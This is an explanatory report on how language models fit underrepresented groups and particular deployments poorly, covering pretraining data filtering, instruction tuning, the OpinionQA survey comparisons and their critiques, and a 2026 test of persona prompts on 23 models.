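# How language models fail underrepresented groups and particular deployments, and what fine-tuning changes

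## How language models are trained, and why some groups and uses are poorly covered

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, and it writes by picking one token after another. Companies use these models in web search, chatbots and the analysis of medical and financial documents, and one model often serves people in many countries and industries.

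That breadth leads to two kinds of failure. On questions of opinion, custom and language, a model's output tends to resemble the people who wrote most of its training text, and it fits other groups less well. A model trained for general use also lacks information about the particular product it is used in, such as who the users are, what the local law allows and which subjects are off limits. People usually propose addressing both with fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

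### From web text to assistant

Training starts with pretraining. The developer runs a vast body of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues text in a way that resembles its training data. If a user types in a question, the model may continue with an answer or another question.

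Few developers publish the full details of how they train their models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used 5.9 trillion tokens, and building the base model took over 90% of the total computing.

Instruction tuning then turns the base model into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3. Contractors wrote example answers for some of about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate answers like these. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the first model to earn higher scores from the reward model. The contractors preferred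 a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. Newer pipelines vary these steps. For example, the Olmo team also mixed instruction examples into the last part of base training, which makes the line between a base model and an assistant less sharp.

Instruction tuning is itself a form of fine-tuning, and Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, class it as not specific to a task. Nearly every model the public uses has been instruction-tuned. So when a study compares a remedy with a model "without fine-tuning", that model is usually an assistant with no training aimed at the group or deployment in question.

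Targeted fine-tuning trains a model further on examples chosen for a particular group or use, such as survey answers from one subgroup or messages that a platform's moderators have already judged. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts, some written by people and some by AI, to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model became better at telling the two apart in German newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it tended to label human text as AI and AI text as human. A few thousand examples can therefore change how a model uses information it already has, and can make it less accurate on text unlike those examples.

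Retraining every weight takes a lot of computing power and leaves the deployer (the organisation that puts the model into a product) with a full-sized copy for each group or product. Hu, Shen and colleagues proposed a less demanding method, low-rank adaptation, in *LoRA* (2021). A layer of the network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes Wx + BAx and training changes only A and B. In GPT-3, a square matrix with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers. If A has four rows and B has four columns, together they hold about 98,000. Applying LoRA to part of the network cut the file saved for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning on tests of language understanding, database queries and summarisation. Most of those tests have reference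 answers, so they don't show whether LoRA is equally good at changing the spread of opinions a model expresses.

Prompting does not change a model's weights. A persona prompt instructs the model to answer as a member of a named group, such as Democrats. A system prompt contains the deployer's standing instructions, which the model receives before any user message. Both cost almost nothing, and a deployer can rewrite them in an afternoon.

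### Who writes the text and who rates the answers

Web pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of over 300 billion pages, made up 76.1% of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix. Academic documents made up 13.6%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04%. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that Common Crawl leaves out anything behind a login. This excludes much of social media, where many people do most of their public writing.

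To find out who makes the pages that remain, *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million English-language websites that have an "about" page. Three quarters belonged to organisations. Among the individuals, artists, writers, designers and others in creative and media work were the most common. Most of the sites that the team could locate were American or British. The sample excludes sites without an "about" page, but there is no obvious reason they would show the opposite pattern.

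Developers then discard most of what they collect. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents and cut them to 38.8 billion with rules that removed spam, adult sites, documents of unusual length and text in languages other than English (the shortage of text in many languages is a separate problem). After removing duplicates, they scored the rest with a quality classifier, a small program trained to recognise text resembling explanations and chatbot conversations. They repeated the best-scoring pages several times and dropped the worst.

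Such pipelines remove more text from some groups than from others, even though no step refers to a social group. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 pretraining collections for African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It appeared in 0.007% of documents in one widely used collection, and the highest share in any collection was 0.18%. In another collection, C4, a blocklist of offensive words removed about 8% of all documents and about 37% of those in African American Language. Three native speakers checked a sample and found that many of the pages flagged as African American Language were lists of search terms or rappers' names, so even these small shares probably include a lot of text that isn't natural speech.

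Filters against harmful content have a similar side effect. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a blocklist of sexual terms caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs caught a slightly higher share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people. Human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged material they read, but there were only two annotators, both students, and the sample leaned towards disputed cases.

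The size of the effect depends on the filter and the group. One set of rules that Lucy and colleagues tested removed between 26% and 31% of pages depending on the region of the world, but between 19% (legal sites) and 47% (women's fashion) depending on the topic. Under those rules, what people write about seems to matter more than where they live.

Instruction tuning adds a second, far smaller set of people. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and chose them partly for how often they agreed with the researchers. The contractors still agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and for most comparisons the team collected only one contractor's judgment. Two years earlier, another OpenAI team wrote in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that a model's raters should include members of the groups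 it will affect. Judging by the 21 who answered a survey, that team's own raters were more likely to be White and American.

Little is known about the annotators who do this work today. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), major developers almost entirely stopped reporting on their annotators' backgrounds after 2022. Google's report on its first Gemini model mentions diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of such disclosures, could not establish whether those initiatives included the preference ratings.

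Even a broader panel of raters might not be enough. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares models' judgements of offensive content with those of annotators from different demographic groups. The models matched the judgements of the largest group, 169 people, least well, and the match was almost equally poor in models from different organisations. The authors suspect that the cause lies in the pretraining text these models share, but they did not test this by changing the text. The result still counts against the idea that recruiting more annotators from a group will by itself bring a model closer to that group.

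### Why a pooled model misses a minority

Even if the filters were even-handed and the raters well chosen, the pretraining objective would still pose a difficulty. The developer minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log q over the text, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. As Sorensen, Moore and colleagues explain in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), this objective pushes a model towards the distribution of the whole training population.

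Suppose a question has two answers, A and B. Of the writers in the training text, 90% belong to a majority that favours A 70/30, and 10% belong to a minority that favours B 80/20. If everyone writes the same amount, the share of A in the text is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65. A model that gives A the probability q has an average loss of −0.65 log q − 0.35 log(1 − q), which is smallest when q is 0.65. Even a model that minimises this loss perfectly therefore differs from the majority's rate of choosing A by five percentage points and from the minority's by 45.

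The way a deployer samples answers from the model can widen the gap. Many products lower the temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, each probability is squared, so A rises from 65% to 0.4225 / (0.4225 + 0.1225), or about 78%. If the software always takes the most likely answer, it gives A every time, although four in five members of the minority prefer B. This also leaves out the three in ten members of the majority who chose B.

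The figure of 65% holds only when the prompt gives no hint of who is speaking, because models also learn which answers go with which kinds of writing. If the phrasing suggests a 50% chance that the writer belongs to the minority, the best estimate for A falls to 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. A persona prompt is meant to lower it to the minority's own 20%. That can work only if the training text contained enough writing recognisably by the minority for the model to learn that figure. If most of the text about a group comes from outsiders, a persona prompt may well produce the outsiders' picture of it.

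Training on ratings pools data from different people a second time. Sorensen and colleagues argue that it assumes a model should fit the "average" human preference and treats disagreement among people as noise. If more raters like A, the reward model learns to score A higher, and reinforcement learning will then probably push B's share below 35%. The basic case for fine-tuning on data from the minority alone is that it changes whose data the model learns from.

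### Measuring how far apart two sets of answers are

Claims that a model fits one group better than another need a measure of fit. Most of the survey-based research compares the share of a group that chose each answer with the probability that the model gives that answer. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses the Wasserstein distance for OpinionQA, its comparison of models with American opinion polls. This distance is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other, where each movement counts as the share moved times the number of steps it travels along the answer scale.

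This measure was chosen because the survey answers are ordered. If every person in a survey answers "a great deal", a model that says "a fair amount" is nearly right, while one that says "not at all" is badly wrong. Simpler measures, based only on whether the answers match, give both models the same score.

For a scale with K options the largest possible distance is K − 1, so dividing by that and subtracting from one gives a similarity score between 0 and 1:

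similarity = 1 − distance / (K − 1)

Suppose people answer a five-point question in the shares (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) and a model gives (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0). The model puts 0.4 too much on the middle option. Matching the people's answers requires moving 0.1 two steps to the first option, 0.1 one step to the second, and 0.2 two steps to the fifth. The distance is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.7, and the similarity is 1 − 0.7/4 = 0.825.

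There is some reason to doubt that this high score shows close agreement. The two averages are almost the same (3.2 for the people, 3.1 for the model), but 30% of the people chose one of the extremes and the model never does. A model that simply assigned 20% to every option would be only 0.2 away from these people and would score 0.95. Scores of this kind bunch near the top, so a score means little without a baseline, such as an even spread or the distance between two human groups.

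With two options the distance is simply the difference in the share choosing A, which makes it easy to score the earlier example.

| How the model answers | Share of A | Similarity to the majority | Similarity to the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from its own probabilities | 65% | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 78% | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Always the likeliest answer | 100% | 0.70 | 0.20 |

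### What it means to represent a group

A high similarity score shows that a model predicts a group's answers. Sorensen and colleagues call a model distributionally pluralistic when it is as likely to give each response as the group is. Someone piloting a survey or simulating a population wants this kind of model. They use a separate term, steerable pluralism, for a model that faithfully adopts a perspective on request.

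A model that predicts a group's opinions well may still serve its members poorly. A widow who asks about survivor's benefits needs a correct answer in words she can use, and the average opinion of widows does not help her. Prediction can even make the service worse if the model treats each person as a typical case of the group. A closer match to a group's opinions is also not always desirable. Santurkar and colleagues give racist views as an example of opinions a model should not reproduce, and they warn developers against treating their score for this match as a target.

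Representation can also mean that a group has a say in how the model behaves. A model can predict a group accurately and serve it well without giving it that say. Working as raters gives members a little influence, but Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors followed instructions written by the researchers, so the model also reflects the researchers' preferences. They suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority when the text affects that minority. Someone must still decide which members speak for the rest, and members can disagree. The three native speakers who worked for Deas and colleagues largely agreed on whether a text came from a real speaker of African American Language, but their agreement on whether it was a harmful stereotype was no better than chance.

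### Why deployment limits are a different gap

A group's opinions exist before a model is trained, so researchers can collect them, and more text from the group ought to help. Deployment limits, meaning what a model should and should not do in one product, exist only once the deployer sets them. A pharmacy chain and a homework service for twelve-year-olds may build on the same model. The pharmacy has to decide whether the assistant may discuss doses, which country's rules it follows, and when it refers a customer to a pharmacist. The web contains thousands of policies on such matters, but a model could not learn from even a larger or fairer sample of it which policy this pharmacy adopted last month.

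General instruction tuning does not supply the missing decisions. The contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' project could not see where an answer would appear, and the researchers acknowledge that whether an output does harm depends on that context. Toxic text is a fault in a chatbot but may be useful to someone building training data for a toxicity filter. A company and its users can also want different things, as when the company hopes to maximise the time people spend on its platform.

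*Whose Alignment?* (2026) argues that because ratings usually go into training as an aggregate, they may encode one consensus where organisations have several policies. In one of the study's domains, models reached similar accuracy in their final decisions even though they differed widely in how closely they followed an organisation's own way of deciding. A deployer who checks only the outputs could therefore approve a model that applies some other organisation's policy, and find out when the two policies call for different decisions.

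A deployer can usually write the limits it set for a deployment into a system prompt. It is much harder to describe in a prompt how a whole population's opinions are distributed across hundreds of questions.

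## Whose opinions a model gives when no group is named (the OpinionQA study)

People who ask a chatbot about gun laws or retirement rarely say whose view they want. The answer then depends on which opinions the model's training made likely, and researchers can compare it with poll responses. Santurkar and colleagues established the method for this comparison in 2023 with OpinionQA. Many later studies copy or criticize the method, and fine-tuning experiments such as SubPOP, which trained models on survey answers from American subgroups, use OpinionQA as a test.

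### How OpinionQA works

The team took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the American polling organisation Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. The questions cover topics including guns, family life, privacy, race and trust in science. Pew records background information about its respondents, so the team could calculate an answer distribution for the American public and for each of 60 groups, such as Democrats, Mormons or people with a family income under $30,000.

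They then gave each model one question at a time, with the options lettered A, B, C and so on. Rather than have the model write a reply, they recorded the probability it gave to each letter as the next token. They then left out the option of refusing and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one. If a model gives A a probability of 0.30, B 0.15 and C 0.05, with the other half spread over irrelevant tokens, its answer distribution is 60%, 30% and 10%. The score for a group is the Wasserstein similarity between the model's distribution and the group's, averaged over all the questions.

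The nine models came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and had between 350 million and 178 billion parameters. Four were base models and five had received further training with human feedback.

### Which groups fitted best and worst

None of the models matched the public's opinions well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Averaged over all topics, most of the models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change, one of the most divisive topics in American politics.

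The base models' answers were closest to those of people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. The answers from OpenAI's human-feedback models were closest to those of liberals and of people with high incomes and a good education. The scores below are for two OpenAI models of the same size, davinci (a base model) and text-davinci-003 (trained with human feedback).

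| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.698 |
| Married | 0.786 | 0.698 |
| Widowed | 0.777 | 0.694 |

The human-feedback model matches the opinions of every group in the table less closely than the base model does, including liberals and people with high incomes. Those two groups rose in the ranking because their scores fell less than those of other groups.

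Santurkar and colleagues also name some groups that all nine models matched poorly: people aged 65 or over, the widowed, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. They point out that almost none of the contractors who rated answers for OpenAI's published research were over 65. But OpenAI has not disclosed who rated answers for its commercial models, so the link between the raters' ages and the poor match is a guess. The gaps are small. In davinci, the oldest group trails the youngest by 0.025, and in text-davinci-003 by 0.002.

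Much of the drop in text-davinci-003 comes from how concentrated its answers were. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and by that measure over 99% of its "respondents" approved of Joe Biden. When the team replaced each political group's answers with the group's most common answer, text-davinci-003 resembled these simplified liberals and moderates more than the real ones. Its lean also varied by topic, and on religion it was closest to conservatives.

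The newest of the nine models tested dates from late 2022, and far more capable models have since replaced them all. OpinionQA's method is still useful, but its group scores don't show which groups' opinions a current model fails to reflect.

### Religious opinion in Asia in 2026

*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, March 2026) applied the method to newer models and to countries where religion matters more in public life. The team tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open-weight models (Llama 3.2, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3), using Pew surveys on religion from 12 countries and territories in East, South and Southeast Asia, including India. Pew publishes the questions only in English, so the team paid translators to translate them into local languages. All five models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

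GPT-4o-mini had a similarity score of 95.2% on questions that do not mention religion and 90.2% on questions that do. Gemini scored 94.6% and 89.9%. The study's figures only partly support Shankar and colleagues' conclusion that models are good at general social opinion and consistently fail on religion. GPT-4o-mini did even worse on questions about demographic matters such as age and education (88.8%). On the team's two main measures, which ignore the order of the options, GPT-4o-mini's results barely differed between religious and other questions, and Gemini was slightly closer to the public on religion than on other subjects.

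These scores compare a model with a whole country, so they provide little information about minorities. To study minorities, the team used IndiBias, a test in which a model judges which of two scenarios about Indian religious identities is more plausible. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and subtracted each group's rating for positive scenarios from its rating for negative ones. A score above zero means the model judged negative scenarios about the group more plausible than positive ones. GPT-4o-mini scored +28.9 for Shia Muslims, +23.3 for Sunni Muslims, +16.8 for Jains and +16.5 for Parsis, compared with −13.0 for Hindus.

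For comparison, a chess player rated 29 points above an opponent can expect to take about 54% of the points, so the tilt is real but mild. It also doesn't simply follow group size, since Sikhs (−9.3) and Christians (−5.0) are minorities in India too, and both came out on the favourable side. The test measures stereotypes about a group, not whether the model gives the opinions the group's members hold.

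In fact the two can come apart. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini had almost the same survey scores on religion. But when the team asked them to choose between a stereotyped and a less stereotyped sentence about a religious group, GPT-4o-mini chose the less stereotyped one about 92% of the time and Gemini about 68%. (Some of Gemini's shortfall came from unusable replies.)

Two simple changes to the prompt helped a little. Opening it with "You are a citizen of" and the country's name moved the answers on religion closer to the public's, but a gap remained. Asking in the local language also helped, but how much depends on the measure. On Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap, Gemma 3 improved from 0.47 to 0.32 in Sri Lanka when the question was in Sinhala. Mistral improved from 0.53 to 0.48 in Korean, and Llama from 0.88 to 0.81 in Taiwan, which is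 still a very poor match. On Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions, Gemma's score improved only from 0.49 to 0.47, and the other two models' scores did not change.

### Whether multiple-choice answers reflect opinions

OpinionQA and the Asian audit both assume that the probability a model gives to a letter reflects the opinion printed beside it. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested this assumption on 43 models with 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a government survey that covers income, schooling, health insurance and similar topics. They asked each question many times with the options in different orders. A model that responds to the content should pick each letter equally often across the orders. Every model showed a substantial bias related to the letter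 A, and the bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer.

Averaging over the orders cancels this bias. After the team did this, the base models gave nearly equal probability to every option of every question. In the census data, answers about a person's sex split almost evenly, but nearly everyone answers "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. The base models split about evenly on both. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even spread than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census data, but it was nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

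How much a group's members agree with one another could explain which groups seem well represented. Suppose a model gives 50% to each option of every two-option question. A group that splits 50/50 gets a similarity score of 1, and a group that splits 80/20 gets 0.7, whichever side the 80% are on. A group whose members mostly agree will therefore look badly represented by any model that splits its answers evenly.

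Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the Pew surveys. The base models best matched people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, and these are the groups in their categories whose answers are closest to an even spread. The answers of people over 65 and widowed people are the furthest from it. Their low scores in OpinionQA may come from how much they agree among themselves, in which case the scores are weak evidence about the training data. Another OpinionQA result supports this explanation. Ada, the smallest of the nine models, had the highest score for nearly every group, and it would be strange if a model with 350 million parameters captured American opinion better than one with 175 billion.

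Santurkar and colleagues anticipated part of the problem and repeated their analysis with the options shuffled. The ranking of models and groups stayed largely the same. This does little to support the results for the base models, because a model that spreads its answers evenly across the options would produce the same ranking in any order. It gives better support to the results for text-davinci-003, whose answers were far from even. After shuffling, that model scored 0.708 for liberals and 0.639 for very conservative people, a slightly wider gap than before.

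The order of the options still affects newer models. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports systematic order effects in every model it tested on four-option OpinionQA questions. The effect was modest for Gemma 12B, whose average distance from human answers ranged from 0.267 to 0.285. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue more broadly against survey-based measures of culture. They tested whether scores stay stable when the test design changes and whether a match on some issues predicts a match on others, and they report significant limitations.

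The objection also makes it harder to interpret *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), which applied OpinionQA to the reward models used in instruction tuning. The groups ranked in a similar order across reward models. Shared training data could produce that result, but so could differences in how evenly each group's opinions are spread.

### Testing models without lettered options

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) avoided answer letters by having models respond to 59 Pew questions about economics in their own words, as if in an interview. A second model then sorted the replies into Pew's categories. The study compared three recent base models with the assistants built from them. The prompt named no group in one condition and named one, such as Republicans or Protestants, in each of six others.

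The base models came closer than the assistants to the human answers in every comparison. Measured by Wasserstein distance, they also came closer than an even spread across the answer options in 20 of 21 cases, which suggests that the lettered format had hidden some of what they had learned about public opinion. On a measure that gives no credit for near misses, they did so in only 11. The assistants did worse largely because they kept giving much the same reply. This result doesn't rely on lettered answers, and it supports OpinionQA's finding that instruction tuning narrows the range of opinion.

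Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) moved further from the survey format in *IssueBench* by testing models on writing requests, since many people ask a chatbot to write something but few ask it to fill in a questionnaire. They collected real requests for writing help, removed the subject from each to leave 3,916 templates ("write a blog about ..."), and combined these with 212 political issues also taken from real conversations. They ran 1,000 of the templates on eight models from late 2024 and had another model classify the stance of each text.

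When the prompt named an issue neutrally, each model had a majority stance on more than 70% of the issues, meaning that at least half of its texts on the issue took the same stance. That stance was sometimes neutral. GPT-4o-mini, for example, had a majority stance on 180 issues, and it was neutral or ambivalent on 69 of them and clearly for or against on 111. Some of this one-sidedness is welcome, since the issues include domestic violence and the Holocaust. But the models also wrote consistently in favour of things Americans disagree about, such as gender-inclusive language.

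Röttger and colleagues compared the models with Democratic and Republican voters on 20 of the issues, using data from iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer political questions. All the models were closer to the Democrats on 17 of the 20. On 10 issues, the models' positions fell outside the range between the two parties' voters. For instance, Democrats on the site were almost evenly split on the death penalty, while the models consistently opposed it.

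The 20 issues may not be typical of American politics, and people who volunteer for a political quiz are not a random sample, but I would not expect either flaw to produce such a lopsided count. A preference for the letter A can't explain it. The objection about format is therefore strong against OpinionQA's ranking of groups for base models, but much weaker against its finding that assistants lean liberal.

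### Accounts and opinions that drop out

A model can also leave people out by giving one answer where sources disagree. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, measured this for facts with a test called ElephantBench. They started from web pages that a standard quality filter would discard and looked for pairs that contradict each other. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another gives it as 27 August. The team kept a question only if independent, authoritative sources supported both accounts and human reviewers approved it. They then had 32 models answer the remaining 1,094 questions from memory.

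The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts on 52.4% of the questions, one account on 45.3%, and neither account or a wrong answer on 2.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each gave both on about 50%. Larger models did much better than small ones, but part of the improvement came from answers that gave only one account. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3.5 models, the share of answers with both accounts rose from 1.7% to 32.3%, and the share with only one rose from 17% to 59.2%.

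Pan and colleagues then counted how many pages in their collection supported each account. When the more common account had more pages, models failed outright less often but gave more partial answers. Complete answers were more frequent when the rarer account had more pages, rising by 15 percentage points with an increase of one standard deviation. This fits the idea that a model needs enough text supporting a minority account before it will reproduce it. But this is only a correlation, and the collection is a stand-in for the models' actual training data.

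ElephantBench covers dates, prices and vote counts, so it is only indirect evidence about opinions. A missing account also does not prove that the model never learned it, because the model may have learned both dates and given only the better supported one. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) suggests that this kind of omission is common. In its tests, a model given a text of about 1,000 words with two contradictory answers almost always gave one and did not mention the other. The prompt asked for only a name, but the model still left most contradictions unmentioned when the researchers removed that instruction.

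In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarised 1,000 people's comments on a policy question. Every model's summaries were less representative of comments from people who considered their own view a minority one. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,208 Americans how well models' answers to 60 questions represented their views, and grouped the participants by their ratings. On average, the eight models' answers adequately covered only 35% to 41% of the opinion groups.

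Current models can often describe a group's opinions even when they would not give those opinions unprompted. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to estimate, in percentages, how particular groups had answered recent surveys. The two models correctly identified the direction of 79% to 83% of the differences between a group and its country. Asking a model to speak as a member of the group may achieve much less. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing the whole demographic identity in a prompt moved a model's answers by less than 2% of their error.

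## Asking a model to answer as a member of a group (a 2026 test of 23 models)

If persona prompts worked well, nobody would need to collect data from a group or train a model to learn its views. Santurkar and colleagues tried these prompts in OpinionQA, and the models still matched the groups' views poorly. That leaves open whether the prompts helped a little, did nothing or made the match worse, and for which groups.

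Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open-weight models by asking them to answer as members of a group. They used rating tasks because companies increasingly use language models instead of people to rate text, and people from different backgrounds often disagree about what is offensive or polite.

### How the test works

The ratings came from existing datasets that record who gave each one. In total, 971 annotators gave 43,402 ratings to 7,210 English texts, or about six per text. They used a five-point scale to rate how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite work emails were or how intimate tweets were. The personas described an annotator's gender, age, race or education, or any two of these. The team dropped groups with too few annotators, including non-binary people, Hispanic people and anyone aged 70 or over.

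The models belong to five families (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3) and have 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Eleven are base models and twelve are assistants, eleven of which were built from those base models. All are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

As in OpinionQA, the team recorded the probability of each answer letter and calculated the Wasserstein similarity to a group's ratings. They did this with and without the persona and subtracted:

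effect of the persona = similarity with it − similarity without it

A positive effect means that the persona moved the model towards the group, and a negative one means that it moved the model away.

One of the texts is a Reddit comment that contains a swear word. The commenter hopes for an end to certain laws and wants old male politicians to stop telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated the comment, and the team also gave it to Llama 70B.

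| | Not offensive at all | 2 | 3 | 4 | Very offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Four women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama, no persona | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |
| Llama as a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
| Llama as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The Wasserstein distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' running totals, counted from the left. For the men these totals are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1, and for Llama answering as a man they are 0.12, 0.58, 0.86 and 0.99. The differences add up to 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.14 + 0.01 = 0.35, so the similarity is 1 − 0.35/4 = 0.91. Without a persona, the distance from the men is 0.97 and the similarity is 0.76, so the persona raised the similarity by about 0.15. For the women, the similarity is 0.64 without a persona and 0.67 with one, a gain of less than 0.04.

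The men and women gave this comment the same average rating, but the men agreed with one another and the women did not, a difference that comparing averages would miss. When asked to answer as a woman, Llama put nearly all its probability on "not offensive at all", although one of the four women found the comment very offensive. Four raters are too few to conclude much about men or women, but the full test includes about 268,000 such comparisons for each model.

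### The match when the prompt names nobody

Without a persona, all the base models and most of the assistants were closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. The average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for assistants. Across all three tasks combined, every model was closest to people with a college degree. Men and women differed by less than 0.01. Base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, and most assistants were closest to the youngest.

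Some of the racial gap comes from the number of annotators. Many texts had only one Black or Asian rater, whose rating falls on a single point of the scale, so a model that spreads its probability over several points scores badly against it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues raised a similar objection to OpinionQA. To account for the difference in rater numbers, Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the comparison with one randomly chosen rating per group for each text. The base models' gaps shrank a lot, and a few reversed. The assistants' gaps also shrank, but every assistant was still closer to White annotators.

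The education result is less consistent across ratings. All 12 assistants were closest to college graduates when rating politeness, but nine were closest to people with a high school education or less when rating offensiveness. The label "college-educated" therefore fits the assistants' default politeness ratings better than their default ratings in general.

### Who gains from a persona

Averaged over all groups, personas made almost no difference to the 12 assistants. They helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged. But the average combines gains for some groups with losses for others. Personas moved the assistants' answers closer to those of White annotators, men, and people with a high school education or a college degree, and further from those of Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with a graduate degree.

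The largest loss for a single trait was 0.033, for Black annotators. On a five-point scale, this is like moving 13% of the probability one step in the wrong direction. The effect is small, but someone who asks an assistant to rate as a Black person gets a worse estimate of Black people's ratings than someone who names no group.

Most of the harm was in the offensiveness ratings, where the loss was 0.074 for Black annotators and about 0.035 each for Asian annotators and women. Black women's loss there was 0.087 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.132), the largest in the study. On intimacy, only Black annotators had a reliable loss (0.018), and on politeness, no minority group did.

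Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as helping majority groups and harming minority groups. That fits the results for race but not for education, where people with at most a high school education gained and people with graduate degrees lost.

The team compared each group's real difference from the average annotator with the change the persona caused in the model's answers. The figures below are for offensiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

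| Group | Real difference from all annotators | Change in the assistants' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Black women | +0.061 | +0.104 |

Women rated the comments' offensiveness almost exactly as the average annotator did, but asking the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings. Black annotators found the comments more offensive than average, and models asked to answer as a Black person exaggerated that difference by about half. The team concludes that a persona prompt brings out a stereotype of the group.

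The exaggeration can't fully explain the worse match, though. A model that started at the overall average, 0.052 below Black annotators' average, and rose by 0.080 would end up only 0.028 above theirs. Many of the assistants probably rated the comments too high from the start, and the persona raised their ratings further. This fits the team's finding that the more a persona raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the worse the match became (a correlation of −0.93).

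On politeness, a similar shift brought the models' ratings closer to everyone's. Without a persona, the models rated the emails 0.38 on average, while people rated them 0.58, and most personas raised the models' ratings. But only 5 of the 11 personas moved the ratings in the direction in which the group differed from the average. For example, Asian annotators gave slightly lower ratings than average, but the Asian persona raised the models' ratings. A persona can therefore bring a model's ratings closer to a group's by correcting a general error, without capturing anything about the group.

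Neither rewording the prompt nor using a larger model improved the effect of personas. When the team rewrote the prompt as an interview in which the respondent states their own identity, the effect on assistants became negative for all 16 groups. Larger models matched annotators better overall, but model size had almost no correlation (0.016) with the effect of a persona.

### What the comparison with base models shows

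In the 11 base models, personas moved the ratings towards every group, by 0.014 on average. In the assistants built from them, personas moved the ratings towards some groups and away from others. Each assistant has the same size and pretraining as its base model, so instruction tuning is the most likely source of the difference.

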